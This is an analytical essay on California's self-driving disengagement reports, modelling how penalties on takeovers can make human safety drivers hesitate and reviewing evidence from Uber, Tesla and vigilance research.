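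Poor results don't easily explain the companies' criticism, since both had good numbers. Cruise's miles per disengagement had risen 134 percent in a year, and Vogt presumably knew this when he wrote, because the reports were due on January 1. Waymo, however, had less to gain from the comparison than before, because it had gone twice as far as Cruise between disengagements in 2018 but only 8 percent farther in 2019. People who had no disengagement rate of their own to defend agreed with the companies. Smith called comparisons between companies "worse than meaningless," and Sam Abuelsamid, an industry analyst, told Hawkins that the reports were "effectively meaningless" because companies had so much discretion and tested in such different places.

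The case for the disengagement reports is that the public had nothing better. Hawkins considered the safety reports that companies published voluntarily little more than marketing. When California revised its rules in 2018, John Simpson of Consumer Watchdog said that crash and disengagement reports gave the public "a window into the state of self-driving technology." He was talking about more than the rate, since his group had read the descriptions and found that 44 of Cruise's 105 disengagements in 2017 involved a failure to respond properly to other drivers.

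The companies objected that the numbers lacked context, but they could have supplied some of it themselves. California's rule already required them to describe the circumstances of each disengagement. Jim McPherson, a lawyer who specializes in autonomous vehicles, told Claims Journal that some of the objections were valid and others came across as "disingenuous," because companies weren't explaining their disengagements adequately. Waymo could have published its simulator results for each takeover, and Cruise could have separated courtesy takeovers from rescues. Smith had long wanted summaries of testing with that kind of detail, and he said no company had released one.

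The critics were right that the disengagement rate is a poor measure of progress, but the reports are still useful, as Simpson argued, because they describe what went wrong.

Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving team and now ran Aurora, also called the rate a misguided benchmark of progress. Aurora had 10.6 disengagements per 1,000 miles, so it had more to gain than Waymo or Cruise if the rate was dropped. But he warned that safety drivers may hesitate to take over when they know others are watching the rate, a danger that the arguments about roads and definitions leave out.

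## How a penalty on takeovers changes the driver's decision

Urmson's warning concerns a safety driver's choice between taking the wheel immediately and giving the software a little longer. The driver has about a second to decide and too little information. An economist would treat this as a decision under uncertainty and weigh the possible consequences of each option by their probability. This approach shows how even a mild penalty on takeovers can lead drivers to accept much more risk.

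### The takeover threshold

Let p be the chance, in the driver's own estimate, that the ADS is about to fail, and let L be the harm that a takeover would then prevent. An unneeded takeover has an ordinary cost, c: the passengers feel a jolt, the car behind may have to brake, and the engineers don't learn what the software would have done. The company may attach a further cost, k, to any takeover that goes on the record. The driver takes over when

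p × L > c + k

The takeover threshold, which is how likely a failure must seem before the driver acts, is therefore (c + k) / L. Strictly, c applies only if the takeover was unneeded, but p is usually so small that this hardly changes the threshold.

The numbers that follow are illustrative. If L is 1,000 and c is 1, a crash is a thousand times as bad as a needless takeover. Without a penalty, k is 0 and the threshold is 1/1,000, or 0.1 percent. If k rises to 9, the threshold becomes 10/1,000, or 1 percent. The penalty alone makes the driver accept ten times as much risk before braking.

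In 1,000 scenes that each have a 0.5 percent chance of failure, there are five failures on average. A driver who faces no penalty takes over every time, which costs 1,000 in total and prevents all five crashes. A driver who faces the penalty never takes over, and the crashes cost 5,000. Holding back still costs that driver less, because 1,000 takeovers would have cost 10,000. But 9,000 of that is the penalty, which exists only because the company imposed it.

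The formula assumes that a driver takes over either at once or never. In practice, drivers can wait, and one who needs more certainty will wait longer. At 45 mph, the car travels 66 feet each second. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the lane 200 feet ahead and the car doesn't slow down. The driver needs half a second to press the brake, during which the car travels 33 feet. If the car then loses 15 mph every second, it needs another 99 feet to stop. A driver who decides at once stops 68 feet short of the pedestrian. One who waits a second stops 2 feet short, and one who waits a second and a half hits the pedestrian at about 25 mph. All three drivers take over, so a higher threshold can do harm by delaying takeovers, even when it doesn't prevent any.

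### A better rate from a more dangerous test

The risk of a road test depends on both the car and the driver. *Safety Drivers for Robocars* (2018), by Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, proposes measuring how often a safety driver misses an incident and combining that figure with how often the car needs help. The driver might miss one incident in 100, or one in 100,000.

Suppose the ADS has one true failure per 1,000 miles. The driver notices it with probability 0.95 and, if they notice it, acts in time with probability 0.98, so they handle 0.95 × 0.98, or about 0.93, failures per 1,000 miles. They also make one precautionary takeover over the same distance that turns out to be unneeded. If the company then starts to discourage takeovers, precautionary ones fall to 0.2 per 1,000 miles, and the probability of acting in time falls to 0.85 because drivers wait longer. The table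 also shows what happens if the software gets twice as good.

| Per 1,000 miles (illustrative) | True failures | Precautionary takeovers | Acted on in time, if noticed | All takeovers | Unhandled failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 1.93 | 0.07 |
| Penalty | 1 | 0.2 | 0.85 | 1.01 | 0.19 |
| No penalty, better software | 0.5 | 1 | 0.98 | 1.47 | 0.03 |
| Penalty, better software | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

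If the company reports every takeover, the penalty nearly doubles its miles per disengagement, from 518 to 993, but the distance between unhandled failures falls from about 14,500 miles to 5,200. The penalty also improves the published rate more than halving the software's failures does, cutting takeovers by 48 percent rather than 24 percent. A company that does both can announce a 69 percent improvement even though about 40 percent more failures go unhandled in its tests than before.

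An unhandled failure may not cause a collision, since the cyclist may stay by the curb. Templeton suggests that a test car and its driver should together be about as safe as an ordinary motorist, who he roughly estimates has a minor collision every 100,000 miles. To meet that standard, no more than about one in seven unhandled failures could end in a collision without the penalty, or about one in nineteen with it.

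The table leaves out takeovers that come too late, which might still be recorded. Including them raises the first two totals to 1.95 and 1.15, so the rate still improves. The table also holds the chance of noticing a failure at 0.95, although that chance falls when drivers stop watching.

All the added danger comes from the drop in timely action. If drivers gave up only needless takeovers and acted on true failures as promptly as before, takeovers would fall to 1.13, unhandled failures would stay at 0.07, and the penalty would be harmless. But drivers can't tell in advance which takeovers are needless, so they probably couldn't become reluctant about only that kind.

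Templeton suggests testing drivers on the road or in simulators to learn how often they miss incidents. A simulator can show whether a driver notices a hazard and how fast they brake. But braking in a simulator carries no penalty, so the same driver may still hesitate on a shift where takeovers count against them.

### How the penalty reaches a driver without an order

Drivers can become reluctant to take over without being told to hold back. Their decision depends on the penalty they expect for a takeover, and they can form that expectation from everyday experience at work.

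A company that sets a goal for miles per disengagement will probably tell its safety drivers about it. California's form listed each car's disengagements next to its mileage, so where drivers kept to the same cars, a manager could have used the form to rank the drivers.

Engineers have good reason to ask why a driver took over, because the answer may help them find a bug. But they can't ask about the times a driver considered taking over and decided to wait, because those decisions aren't recorded. After a few months, a driver may have explained dozens of takeovers without ever being asked to explain a decision to wait. Even friendly questions take up time at the end of a shift.

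A takeover can carry a very high penalty during an hour-long demonstration. Jalopnik quoted Vogt complaining that companies restricted pickup points and maneuvers on such rides because audiences took an untouched wheel to mean the technology was ready. He was talking about how companies set up the ride, but a safety driver with an investor in the back seat also knows that everyone hopes there won't be a takeover.

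The effect of a bonus depends on its terms. If drivers lose a fixed sum for each takeover, the penalty is the same all month. If they earn the bonus only for a month with no takeovers, the first takeover costs them the whole bonus and later ones cost nothing. The pressure not to take over is then greatest on a driver who reaches the last afternoon of the month without a takeover.

Drivers on short contracts may feel a penalty for takeovers even when no bonus depends on avoiding them. If they don't know how the company decides whom to keep, they may guess that takeovers count against them, which can be enough to make them hesitate to take over.

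### Rewarding the part of a job that is easy to count

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The disengagement rate is an example, because drivers can lower it by taking over less often, without any change in the software.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) works out when an employer should not reward a task, even though it can be measured. It begins with a dispute over paying teachers according to test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the exam and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. In 1989, a teacher in South Carolina even gave her students the answers to improve her own rating.

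The two economists prove a version of the critics' point for a building contractor. The homeowner can measure some of the contractor's work, such as finishing on time, but not the rest, such as attention to detail. In the model, a job done with no attention to detail is worthless, and the two kinds of work are equally tiring. The contractor will willingly do a certain amount of work without a bonus. On a fixed wage, the contractor doesn't mind how that work is divided and will follow the homeowner's wishes. With any bonus for punctuality, however small, the contractor puts all the effort into finishing on time, and the job becomes worthless. The best contract of the kind they study therefore pays a fixed wage and no bonus, even if the contractor is indifferent to financial risk.

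A safety driver's takeovers are easy to count, but it is much harder to measure whether the driver catches failures in time. By the same reasoning, the driver's pay and prospects should not depend on the count at all. The driver also faces a more direct conflict than the teacher does. A teacher can drill grammar in the morning and discuss essays in the afternoon, but a safety driver cannot brake for a cyclist without adding to the count.

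This rules out one of the remedies that Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend, giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A company can still separate the people who analyze takeovers from the people who decide which drivers to keep.

A fixed wage relies on drivers to stay attentive willingly, and they may not do so through hours of watching a car drive itself. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that employers should restrict private activities most strictly where performance is hard to measure. This finding supports AVSC's ban on personal phones, which removes a distraction without giving drivers a reason to avoid braking.

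### Koopman's and Templeton's versions

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that companies have a reason to ask drivers to wait longer before taking over. A company that tells its drivers to take over extra quickly gets a worse published disengagement rate, and its next round of funding may depend on that rate. Koopman thinks that in a competitive market, people can persuade themselves that letting the car handle a borderline case is probably safe enough, and he doesn't accuse companies of deliberately asking drivers to wait.

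In Koopman's hypothetical example, a test car is about to run a red light late at night. The driver, who has been told to keep the numbers looking good, sees no cross traffic and doesn't intervene. This choice is tempting because, in the model's terms, both the chance of a crash and the benefit of braking seem close to zero on an empty street. But the driver has only a second or two to judge, in the dark, whether the street is empty. The company's disengagement count also won't show that its car runs red lights.

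Koopman wants states to stop requiring disengagement reports and instead collect measures of how safe the testing is. In *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Koopman and Osyk argue that a company's case for testing on public roads must account for both the failures it expects and how well human supervisors handle them in practice. The disengagement rate combines these two factors in a single number.

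Templeton (2019), in *California Is Collecting the 2019 Robocar Disengagement Reports. It Should Stop*, similarly criticized the state for measuring the quality of prototypes when the public interest lay in the safety of testing. He wrote that its metric pushed companies toward acts that might be unsafe. In the comments, he proposed making crashes by self-driving cars cost two or three times what a negligent human driver would pay, at least in the early years.

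Templeton's proposal would raise L instead of removing k. In the earlier example, tripling L lowers the threshold from 1 percent to 0.33 percent, whereas abolishing the penalty lowers it to 0.1 percent. The company would pay the extra damages, so they would change the driver's decision only if the company passed its concern on to the driver.

Two years later, Templeton (2022), in *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more*, wrote that it was hard to find a metric that companies wouldn't fudge or, worse, take risks to improve. He wanted companies to tell drivers to take over if anything seemed "at all scary," without the metric penalizing that caution. He also judged that the safety driver system was "working very well" in California, since the drivers were catching the prototypes' mistakes and accidents were extremely rare. But rare accidents are weak evidence that the incentives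 did no harm, because failures that drivers don't handle can become much more common before one of them hurts somebody.

### Fear of blame

One reply is that drivers have more to fear from a crash than from a manager. A driver who holds back and hits someone may lose the job, face prosecution and have to live with having hurt a person. These consequences increase L as the driver sees it. To cancel a penalty of 9 and bring the threshold back to 0.1 percent, L would have to rise tenfold, from 1,000 to 10,000. A driver who fears prison could plausibly put L that high.

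Fear of a crash offsets the penalty for taking over only to the extent that the driver believes a crash is likely. If the driver thinks the probability of a crash, p, is zero, then the expected loss, p × L, is also zero, however large the loss L would be. But the driver may be penalized for every takeover, and on the same day. A safety driver may go years without a crash and have to explain many takeovers in that time.

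Drivers can also be blamed for taking over. A driver who takes over to swerve around a cyclist and hits a parked car has caused a crash that the software might have avoided.

### Counting takeovers without judging drivers

A company can record every takeover without holding any of them against the driver. Templeton's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) describes drivers who are trained to take over if they feel at all uncomfortable. It treats some needless takeovers as expected, since replaying them in a simulator can identify them later. His 2022 article suggested four categories for sorting takeovers: dangerous acts that would have ended in contact, traffic violations without contact, cars that blocked traffic through excessive caution, and cases where the simulation showed the driver's concern to be misplaced. A company that sorted takeovers this way would not need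 to discourage drivers from being cautious to improve its count.

But the same sorting produces a list of needless takeovers, which a manager can match to the drivers who made them. The sorting can lower or raise the penalty for taking over, depending on who sees the list and what they do with it.

The California Code of Regulations let companies leave precautionary takeovers out of their reports, but this may not have protected cautious drivers. Drivers have to act before anyone has classified the takeover, and their employers judge them by internal records, which may include every takeover.

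Some evidence also suggests that drivers remained cautious. In Stanford CIS's *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber's Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help*, Smith thought one week of Uber's figures suggested that drivers regularly intervened out of caution, even when an accident might not have been imminent. And if complex streets make some takeovers almost unavoidable, as Vogt argued in the post quoted by GM Authority, no penalty will eliminate precautionary takeovers. A penalty could still make them less frequent. In the worked example, drivers under pressure make one every 5,000 miles instead of one every 1,000.

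The California DMV gave a different reason for dropping the old reports in 2026. It wanted data that reflected actual performance issues rather than "conservative safety practices." Its objection was that the data were noisy, which could be true even if the reports made no driver less careful.

### What each side needs to be true

Koopman and Templeton are right about a company's drivers only if those drivers believe that takeovers count against them, and the belief is strong enough to change their decisions despite their fear of a crash. It must also make them reluctant to make necessary takeovers, not just needless ones. This last condition is the easiest to accept, because the two kinds look alike when the driver has to decide. Whether drivers believe that takeovers count against them will vary from company to company, and the model can't be used to determine this.

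The replies succeed if any one of these conditions fails. Drivers might fear a crash so much, and recognize danger so reliably, that the penalty makes no difference. They might also judge the road well enough to give up only the takeovers that didn't matter. A more realistic possibility is that the company keeps the takeover count out of its decisions about pay, shifts and contracts, since it can arrange this. But its drivers have to believe it, and a promise in the handbook won't reassure them if a colleague with many takeovers has just lost her job.

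A company could test the penalty's effect on its own drivers. It would keep the software and routes the same, promise half the drivers that nobody would question their takeovers, and search both groups' logs for true failures, including those where nobody took over. If the drivers without this promise braked later or less often in these cases, the penalty would be changing their decisions. Outsiders can't make this comparison, so they have to rely on what drivers and managers have revealed about how the company treated takeovers.

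## Evidence that drivers were pressed to hold back

Most of what drivers and managers have revealed concerns Uber and Tesla. Leaked documents show that Uber had a target for how far its cars should go between takeovers, but the two former drivers who described the job to CityLab complained mainly about long hours and monotony. Tesla test drivers and a former manager describe a practice of taking over only at the last moment, which the manager said was meant to collect data.

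### What Uber counted in 2017

Uber called a takeover an "intervention." In March 2017, reporters obtained some of the company's internal figures. Morris (2017), in *Uber Sharply Lags Competition in Self-Driving Progress*, summarized documents that the news site Recode had received. In the week ending March 8, Uber's cars drove just over 20,000 miles and averaged 0.8 miles per intervention, slightly less than at the end of January. BuzzFeed News described a second document, a performance report on two Arizona routes, in the article that Stanford CIS excerpted.

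Uber also kept two narrower counts. An intervention was "critical" if the system handed control back or the driver took over to prevent a likely collision. A "bad experience" was hard braking, a jerk or anything else that might startle a passenger.

| Uber, early March 2017 | Miles per intervention | Miles per "bad experience" | Miles per serious intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| All test cars | 0.8 | not given | 200 |
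| Scottsdale Road | 0.67 | 2 | not given |
| Arizona State University loop | 1.3 | 7 | no "critical" ones in 449 miles |

The 200-mile figure is the average distance between takeovers that prevented a serious accident. At that rate, about 100 of the week's roughly 25,000 interventions, or one in 250, did so.

Data from the university loop support Bryant Walker Smith's view, which Stanford CIS posted, that the drivers regularly intervened out of caution. At 1.3 miles per intervention, there were about 345 interventions in 449 miles, none of them critical. Uber pointed out that its count could include times when the car returned control near the end of a trip. Even if all 128 passenger trips in the report were on the loop and each ended that way, about 217 interventions would remain, or about one every two miles.

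Drivers who were afraid to touch the wheel are unlikely to have taken over this often. The software was rough, so some of these takeovers were probably necessary for a tolerable ride, and Smith warned against drawing conclusions from a single week. Still, the documents are good evidence that Uber's drivers were not holding back much in early 2017. They don't show whether this changed over the following year.

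### The 13-mile target

In March 2018, days after the Tempe crash, The New York Times reported on Uber's self-driving program, using a hundred pages of internal documents and interviews with people who knew it. According to Jalopnik's *Uber's Autonomous Test Cars Lagged Behind Competitors Before The Arizona Crash*, the documents showed that the cars were failing to meet a target of 13 miles per intervention. Boing Boing (2018) misreported this target as the cars' actual average.

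The target of 13 miles per intervention was about 16 times the average a year earlier. If Uber was still counting the same events, meeting it would have meant about 1,500 interventions instead of 25,000 over 20,000 miles. Without the 100 takeovers that prevented serious accidents in 2017, the average would have risen only from 0.800 to 0.803 miles, so better software in those cases alone would have made almost no difference. Uber could reach 13 miles only by getting rid of small takeovers, including precautionary ones, such as those for a jerky turn or an uncertain approach to a parked truck.

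Better software would prevent many small takeovers, but so would drivers tolerating more before they took over. A separate count of serious interventions could help distinguish these explanations, since those would also have become rarer if the software had improved across the board, but would have stayed about as common if drivers had merely become more tolerant. Jalopnik gives only the total number of takeovers for 2018, as does Matousek in *Uber employees were reportedly panicking to give their new CEO a glitch-free*.

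Uber's failure to meet the target is weak evidence against severe pressure on drivers, because they could have improved the disengagement rate by waiting longer to take over. But milder pressure could have reduced takeovers by too little to meet the target.

An Uber spokesperson told CityLab (2018) that the company's miles per intervention shouldn't be taken as a sign of how safe its tests were. This is consistent with the target, since a company can use a number to track its software without treating it as a safety score. But if the target included every intervention, a driver who braked out of caution lowered the figure as much as one who prevented a crash. A target for critical interventions alone would have left drivers freer to take over as a precaution.

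### A ride for the chief executive

Dara Khosrowshahi, who became Uber's chief executive in 2017, had considered shutting down the self-driving program. He was due to visit the Phoenix operation in April 2018. According to a Times passage quoted by Boing Boing, people familiar with the operation said the Arizona team saw the visit as a critical opportunity to show its progress and wanted to give him a ride without human intervention. Jalopnik adds that the plan was to take him through difficult, unpredictable road conditions.

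This anonymous testimony describes what a team hoped for and doesn't include an instruction to the safety driver. The Tempe crash happened before the visit, and Uber suspended testing, so nobody can know how the safety driver would have behaved. It is reasonable to infer that a driver who knew the program had nearly closed would have been reluctant to brake with the chief executive in the car.

Reporters found more direct evidence of pressure on the engineers. According to employees and documents cited by Business Insider, Uber turned off emergency braking partly to impress Khosrowshahi. *At an All-Hands Meeting, Uber CEO Said The Company Deserves Some Fault*, a Slashdot summary of the outlet's investigation, mentions pressure on engineers to tune the car for a smoother ride before a year-end demonstration. Uber, however, told the NTSB that it limited emergency braking out of concern that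 false alarms would cause extreme maneuvers. Whatever the reason, a car that brakes less readily depends more on its driver to take over in an emergency. Pressure on the engineers therefore made it more dangerous for drivers to hold back, even if nobody asked them to.

Otto, a self-driving truck company that Uber bought in 2016, completed a demonstration with nobody at the wheel, delivering a load of beer along 120 miles of Colorado highway while the driver sat in the back. According to a BuzzFeed News article excerpted by Stanford CIS, a state planning document records a month of trials with safety drivers, followed by five consecutive runs, totaling 625 miles, without human intervention. If five such runs in a row were a condition for going ahead, a takeover on the fifth would have meant that the first four no longer counted. The pressure not to take over would then have been strongest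 just before the end, as with a bonus for a month without takeovers. This pressure is an inference, since the document is evidence only for the runs.

Steven Shladover, who chaired a national research committee on vehicle automation, told BuzzFeed News that these runs showed nothing about safety, because crashes happen when another driver does something stupid. A few hundred uneventful miles are also unlikely to show whether a safety driver would have hesitated to take over.

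### What Uber's drivers described

CityLab interviewed two former Uber safety drivers after the Tempe crash. One was Ryan Kelley, who had worked in Pittsburgh. The other had worked in Tempe and remained anonymous because of a non-disclosure agreement. Uber had fired both men earlier that year, Kelley for rolling through a stop sign, which he disputed, and the other for using his phone in a moving car.

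Kelley told CityLab that drivers never had mileage goals but that some managers pressed him to cover more distance and skip breaks. Uber replied that drivers could rest for 10 to 15 minutes whenever they needed to, without consequences. Kelley had reason to resent the company, but his account is specific, and he acknowledged that there were no mileage goals even though claiming otherwise would have helped his case.

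Pressure to cover more distance differs from pressure to avoid takeovers. Drivers can brake whenever they are unsure about a cyclist and still finish the route, because each takeover takes only a few seconds. Skipping breaks is more likely to make drivers too tired to notice a hazard than to make them reluctant to take over. Both men said their attention drifted after long stretches in which the car needed no help. CityLab does not report either of them complaining that Uber discouraged takeovers.

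Some of the Times's sources described the opposite instruction. According to Jalopnik, Uber had two groups of drivers in the Phoenix area. One group put the cars through "stress" situations that would have ended in a crash without a takeover. The other carried customers, and Uber encouraged those drivers to take control to prevent small annoyances such as a sharp turn or hard braking. These sources are also anonymous, but they describe what Uber told its drivers about when to take over.

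The encouragement may not have lasted. Uber later merged the two groups, and the NTSB found that the company stopped carrying passengers in November 2017 to focus on development. Without passengers, drivers had less reason to take over for comfort. They may have become more tolerant of rough driving in the months before the crash, while the company was trying to reach 13 miles. This is an inference from the dates, and no driver quoted in these accounts described such a change.

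In Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars*, a former engineer recalled that drivers also felt Uber made them drive in circles and that "their feedback was not changing anything." If drivers believe engineers will ignore a minor error, they have less reason to take over and report it. But this is one person's secondhand account.

### Uber's rules for an emergency

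The NTSB's report on the Tempe crash contains what looks like an official instruction to hold back. According to a footnote, Uber expected the driver to intervene "only if circumstances were truly collision-imminent" and not because of a system error or a misclassified object.

Taken literally, this would set a very high threshold for taking over. It would also require drivers to distinguish a misclassification from an emergency, which they cannot do in time. If the software mistakes a pedestrian for something harmless, the car may keep going until a collision is imminent. A driver who waits until then gives up most of the time available for braking.

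However, the footnote appears in a passage about emergencies, which Uber defined by how hard the car would have to brake. Uber worried that its software would detect hazards that did not exist, and it may have meant only that drivers shouldn't maneuver violently because of a false alarm. The footnote is an investigator's summary. It doesn't cite an Uber document or explain how the company conveyed this expectation to drivers, and it can't establish what a driver on an ordinary shift believed.

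Other details in the same report show that Uber expected drivers to take over even when there was no danger. After a driver took over, the car's tablet displayed two buttons for ten seconds. "Critical" was for potentially hazardous situations, and "Autonomy" was for the rest, usually when the car had done something odd. Uber would not have needed the second button if it had wanted takeovers only before a collision. In training, drivers also practiced on a closed course with motorized dummies, where they learned to scan for jaywalkers and anticipate hazards.

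Each takeover did create a little extra work for the driver. Uber told drivers to press one of the buttons if they could, and then to pull over or finish the route before reporting the event to their supervisor. The rule made sense because engineers needed the information, but drivers did not have to report a decision to wait.

The NTSB found no sign that Uber tied rewards to the disengagement count. The listed criteria for Uber's performance award were professionalism, collaboration, and initiative or ownership. A supervisor who disliked frequent takeovers could have marked a driver down for professionalism, but no document or testimony here shows that anyone did. The most serious offenses in Uber's disciplinary rules were those that endangered people, such as using a phone while operating a car.

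Uber also blamed a driver for a mistake the car had made. On the first day of its San Francisco trial in December 2016, one of its cars ran a red light. The company called this human error, but the Times later reported that the car had been driving itself, according to the article that Stanford CIS excerpted. A driver who followed the news could conclude that failing to take over was risky as well.

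### Tesla's instruction to wait

In 2024, Business Insider published interviews with nine current and former drivers and three engineers who worked on Project Rodeo, a Tesla program for testing its driver-assistance software. The Drive summarized the interviews. The interviewees were from California, Florida and Texas, and most remained anonymous. One of the project's several teams, "golden manual", drove by the rules without any driver assistance. Another, "critical intervention", let the software handle the whole drive and intervened only to prevent a collision. None of the interviewees had been in a crash involving the software.

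Javier Medrano, who ran Tesla's test operation in Houston in 2024, has since made a similar claim under his own name. Tesla fired him in May 2025. His lawsuit alleges that Tesla trains its operators to wait until the last possible moment to take over so that it can gather data, according to SlashGear's *Ex-Tesla Manager Labels Self-Driving Car Tests 'Highly Dangerous' In New Lawsuit*. *Fired Tesla manager says Full Self-Driving cars were 'rolling hazards'* (Campbell, 2026) covers the same dispute.

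Medrano was in a position to know how the operators worked, but he also has a financial interest in the case because he wants his job back, along with lost pay and a stock award. His main complaint is about staffing. He says Tesla made him responsible for 38 vehicles running around the clock, although its own limit was 15 operators per manager, and he blames understaffing and defective safety protocols for a collision. Kenney (2026), in *New Lawsuit From Tesla Manager Calls Self-Driving EVs 'Rolling Hazards'*, also emphasizes overwork. The court has scheduled the first pretrial conference for November 19, 2026, and has not yet tested his allegations.

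Medrano may have read the earlier coverage, so the two accounts may not be independent. But they agree on the main point, and they come from people who did the work and someone who supervised it. They are much stronger evidence of holding back than anything from Uber, because they describe how drivers were supposed to behave and not just a target that might have influenced them.

Tesla's alleged reason for having drivers wait differs from the one Koopman and Templeton worried about. Tesla would be placing a high value on the data lost when a driver takes over early. In the model of the driver's decision, that loss is one of the ordinary drawbacks of an unneeded takeover. Abolishing the published disengagement rate wouldn't change it. Neither would a promise not to penalize drivers for takeovers, because their job would still be to wait.

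The practice is risky even with an excellent driver. In the earlier example at 45 mph, waiting one second used up almost all of the driver's room to stop. A driver who waits until the last possible moment has no margin for misjudging the distance or reacting slowly.

### Tesla's robotaxi monitors

Tesla began carrying passengers in its Austin robotaxis in 2025 with a safety monitor in each car. Most of the evidence from these rides comes from passengers, who can see a monitor take over but not the instructions the monitor was given.

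In July 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted a customer's post calling a 42-minute ride "almost perfect," except that the safety driver had to intervene at a railroad crossing. A Business Insider reporter took five rides the same month. The OECD's *Tesla Robotaxi Test Rides Require Human Intervention After AI Driving Errors* (2025) lists several mistakes, including driving the wrong way on a one-way street, and reports that safety operators or remote staff had to step in.

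These monitors intervened even though a passenger was watching and likely to write about it, so an audience doesn't always prevent takeovers. But passengers couldn't tell how often a monitor considered taking over and waited. On the one-way street, the car made its mistake before anyone corrected it. The monitor might have missed the sign or might have been giving the software a chance to recover.

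In January 2026, Elon Musk announced that robotaxis were running in Austin without a monitor inside. Hurd (2026), in *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin ‘Without Safety Monitors’ Are Accompanied by Cars*, reported that monitors were following the robotaxis in separate cars. Hurd also reported that the software Tesla sells to customers used to shut down after certain errors and tell the driver to take over immediately, whereas the newer version keeps trying to recover on its own.

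Alex Roy and a group of enthusiasts used this version to drive from Los Angeles to New York without a takeover. Roy told Hurd that the recovery feature had activated twice and succeeded both times. With the older version, the trip would have included at least two takeovers. Taking the wheel during either recovery would have ended the record attempt, so whoever was in the driver's seat may well have been tempted to wait, although Hurd doesn't report that anyone was.

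### Instructions to take over when in doubt

Several companies have described policies that encouraged drivers to take over. In its report for 2016, Waymo wrote that it told its drivers to take control if they had any doubt about safety. Cruise and some of the companies that filed reports for 2022 and 2023 also attributed takeovers to caution.

These are mostly the companies' own statements, and a company benefits from attributing its takeovers to caution, especially when the count is high. But Waymo gave this explanation while its rate was among the best in the state, and the many thousands of disengagements it left out of its count are at least consistent with drivers taking over freely.

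Drivers who are told to be cautious can still face pressure from other sources not to take over. At different times, Uber encouraged one group of drivers to take over for a sharp turn and set a target that discouraged every takeover. A driver who hears both has to guess which matters more to the supervisor.

### The missing link to California's reports

No driver, manager or leaked document described here links pressure on drivers to California's disengagement reports. Uber's target applied to Arizona, which did not require these reports. The Times, as quoted by Jalopnik, also reported that Uber had not tested in California long enough to have to file one. Its cars had returned to San Francisco only in March 2017, and under the state's schedule, a company that received its permit that month would not have had to report until January 2019. Medrano's fleet was in Texas, and Tesla had reported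 only 12.2 autonomous miles in California for 2019.

The reports may still have had an indirect influence. To show how far behind Uber was, the Times cited the figures that its competitors had filed in California, about 5,600 miles per intervention for Waymo and 1,200 for Cruise. Uber's managers could read those figures too, and their target of 13 miles must have looked embarrassing in comparison. But Koopman's red light example is hypothetical, and Urmson's warning didn't name a company whose drivers had hesitated. The claim that California's rule made drivers hold back therefore rests on reasoning about incentives.

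These sources also don't measure how the same drivers behave with and without a target. Uber's figures from 2017 and 2018 can't be used to measure this because the software, the crews and possibly the definition of an intervention changed in between. A better comparison would have been possible while Uber had two groups of drivers in Arizona with different instructions. If both groups had met the same situations with the same software, comparing their logs could have shown how much later the "stress" drivers took over.

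## Why drivers stop watching as the software improves

The two former Uber drivers who spoke to CityLab said their attention drifted when they went a long time without having to intervene. Psychologists attribute such lapses mainly to two processes.

The vigilance decrement is the decline in how well people detect rare signals the longer they watch for them. It occurs with or without automation. Automation complacency is insufficient monitoring of an automated system, typically because the system seldom fails. It depends on what a person expects of the system, so rest doesn't remove it. A driver who is new to the software may be watching less well by the middle of the first morning, while one who has ridden the same route for months without trouble may already be complacent when the car leaves the depot.

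### Half an hour on watch

During the Second World War, British aircrews used radar to search the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. The observers were well trained and motivated, yet they missed more and more radar blips as a flight went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies chapter on keeping tank crews alert, describes his experiments. Participants watched a clock-like dial that stood in for a radar screen and reported whenever the pointer made a double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first 30 minutes, then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. In many later experiments with other tasks, the decline was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

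A participant who fails to report a signal may have been daydreaming, may have become worse at telling a double step from a single one, or may have noticed something but wanted to be surer before reporting it. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, describes a long dispute over these explanations. In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory found that people became more reluctant to report signals, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that they became less able to detect them. The review accepts that both can happen and warns that lapses of attention are hard to distinguish from a mixture of the two.

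People in these experiments were reluctant to report signals even though no employer was discouraging them. *Vigilance and Target Detection* suggests that they may have learned how rare the signals were. The same could happen to a safety driver who is paying full attention. Suppose the car approaches a cyclist without slowing, and that this is 50 times as likely when the software is about to fail as when it isn't. If the software fails in one of every 10,000 encounters with cyclists, the chance of a failure is now about 0.5 percent. If better software fails in one of every 100,000, the chance is only about 0.05 percent. The driver in the earlier example who faced no penalty took over at 0.1 percent, so that driver would brake with the old software and wait with the new. Waiting is reasonable if the driver's estimate is right, but a new bug could make the estimate far too low.

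Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, tested whether the decrement also appears in automated driving. Their participants watched the road for hazards for 40 minutes in a simulated automated car. They detected 30 percent fewer hazards at the end than at the beginning, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), and they reacted more slowly. In a follow-up study, performance fell by as much as 21 percent over 40 minutes, according to Auto Dealer Today's *Study: Danger of Driverless Vehicles Grows With Time* (2019). Greenlee told Rice University (2019) that drivers had to stay alert until automated systems were completely reliable, and that his research "clearly shows that is not happening."

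A 30 percent fall in detections can mean a much larger percentage rise in misses. Suppose a driver catches 95 of 100 hazards at the start and 30 percent fewer, about 67, at the end. Misses then rise from 5 to 33, more than sixfold. For a driver who catches only 70 at the start, misses rise from 30 to 51.

Other simulator results are milder. *Mind the road* found no significant overall effect of time or automation on how quickly people responded to hazards. Responses did slow slightly over the drive when the car was automated, and stayed about level when people drove themselves. Greenlee and colleagues found an effect in the same direction, but its size here is less alarming.

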